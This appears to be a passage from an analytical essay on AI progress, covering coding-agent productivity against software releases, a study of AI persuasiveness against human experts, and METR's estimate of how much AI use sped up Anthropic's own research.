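Researchers measured developers' activity in *commits*, the sets of changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of software releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use didn't rise.

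Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which human work limits what AI can add. They measure how easily AI effort can replace human effort with an *elasticity of substitution*, which they estimate at 0.25. A value near zero means that each is of little use without the other. If AI and people start with equal weight, this value gives

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. An increase of 180% makes *A* 2.8, and output then rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and release the product. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

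The estimated effect on programming as a whole is smaller still. Daniotti and colleagues (*Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, 2026) looked for Python functions that AI had probably written. They estimate that AI wrote about 29% of new functions in the United States and had raised developers' output by 3.6%. This average includes older tools and developers who used AI little or not at all, so it doesn't contradict the much larger effect on people who adopted the latest agents.

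These results are compatible with rapid improvement at writing code, but they limit what we can conclude from it. A company gains little from writing code faster if its customers don't want more software or its staff can't review the code.

### Persuasion without an exact checker

Persuasion is a harder case for the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament.

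The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand and practise for hours, and were competing for bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems remained more persuasive after the experts had used a coaching tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments.

No checker can measure exactly how persuasive a message is, because the same words may convince one reader and annoy another. But researchers can ask many people for their opinions before and after a conversation and compare the averages. This feedback is noisy, but a company with millions of conversations could average out much of the noise.

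The AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they could supply more information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts matched it. The systems probably acquired the knowledge behind their messages from general training on text, and the experiments don't suggest that trial and error at persuasion produced the advantage.

An AI system can thus outperform experts at a task that has no exact checker if it already has broad knowledge and writes much faster than they do. This supports Karnofsky's idea that general skills carry over to new tasks. We can't tell from this how fast AI persuasion has improved, or whether an exact checker would have sped up that improvement.

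### Dividing the credit

While scores were rising, developers used more computing power, built larger models, collected better data, let models write longer answers and did much more reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores reflect the combined effect of these changes.

In 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate two causes of improvement by comparing models trained to reason at length with earlier models. He compared their scores when answers were about equally long and when the newer models could write much more. Most of the gains came with the longer answers, so he attributed the gains mainly to *inference-time computing*, the computing a model uses while it works on a task.

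This matters because developers pay for training once but pay for longer answers every time the model is used. If better scores depend mostly on longer answers, each copy of a trained model needs the extra computing to achieve them. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, which makes this less of a lasting obstacle.

The effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers are hard to separate because training teaches a model to use a longer answer well. Suppose an old model scores 20% with short answers and 22% with long ones. After reinforcement learning, it scores 28% with short answers and 60% with long ones. Training alone added 8 points and length alone added 2, but together they added 40. Most of the gain depends on having both, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

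*METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the faster growth since 2024 to increased spending on reinforcement learning, and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers at first spent only a small share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, so they had room to increase it quickly. If a developer starts at 1% of its budget and multiplies the amount by ten each year, that amount will equal the original budget after two years. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. METR's November results do not yet show a general slowdown.

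METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a more detailed attempt to work out how much each factor contributed to progress. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and used the company's own index of benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

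METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If progress is now twice as fast, the added AI help would account for about 40% of current progress.

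The estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also raised the possibilities that the index may exaggerate the improvement, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

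Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding doesn't rule this out completely, because a company can spend more on experiments and staff without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

Even if METR is right about the 80%, the figure measures how much AI helps research, not how much progress comes from making many attempts and selecting the best. Most of Anthropic's researchers use AI as an assistant, and it may save them time by explaining code or writing a program correctly on the first try, which involves little trial and error.

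### Why the record can't settle the cause

Progress can look faster on tasks that are easy to check, even if easy checking doesn't speed it up. Researchers prefer to build benchmarks that a program can score, so there are many results for mathematics and programming and few for management or policy advice. Progress in management and policy advice might be slow, or it might only seem slow because nobody has measured it well.

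Developers also spend more on some tasks than on others. Programming has good automatic tests, many paying customers and a direct use in AI research. If a company spends 50 times as much on training for programming as on training for legal advice, the extra spending could explain faster progress in programming. But the company may spend more because good tests make each training run more useful. Comparing progress on two tasks with the same budget would then leave out part of the advantage that good tests provide.

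Progress on METR's test-design task is evidence against the theory that AI systems improve only on tasks with exact checkers. Scores also rose quickly in mathematics and games but much more slowly in driving, which would be a surprising coincidence if feedback made no difference. Feedback therefore probably matters, but these patterns can't show how much.

Researchers could get a better answer by training copies of the same model on the same problems, with the same amount of computing, and varying only the checker's feedback. One copy could receive exact results immediately, while others could receive results after a delay, with a known error rate, or for only a small sample of attempts. Separate tests with exact answers would show how much each change slowed learning. Repeating the experiment with different models and tasks would show whether the effect is general enough to support the argument.
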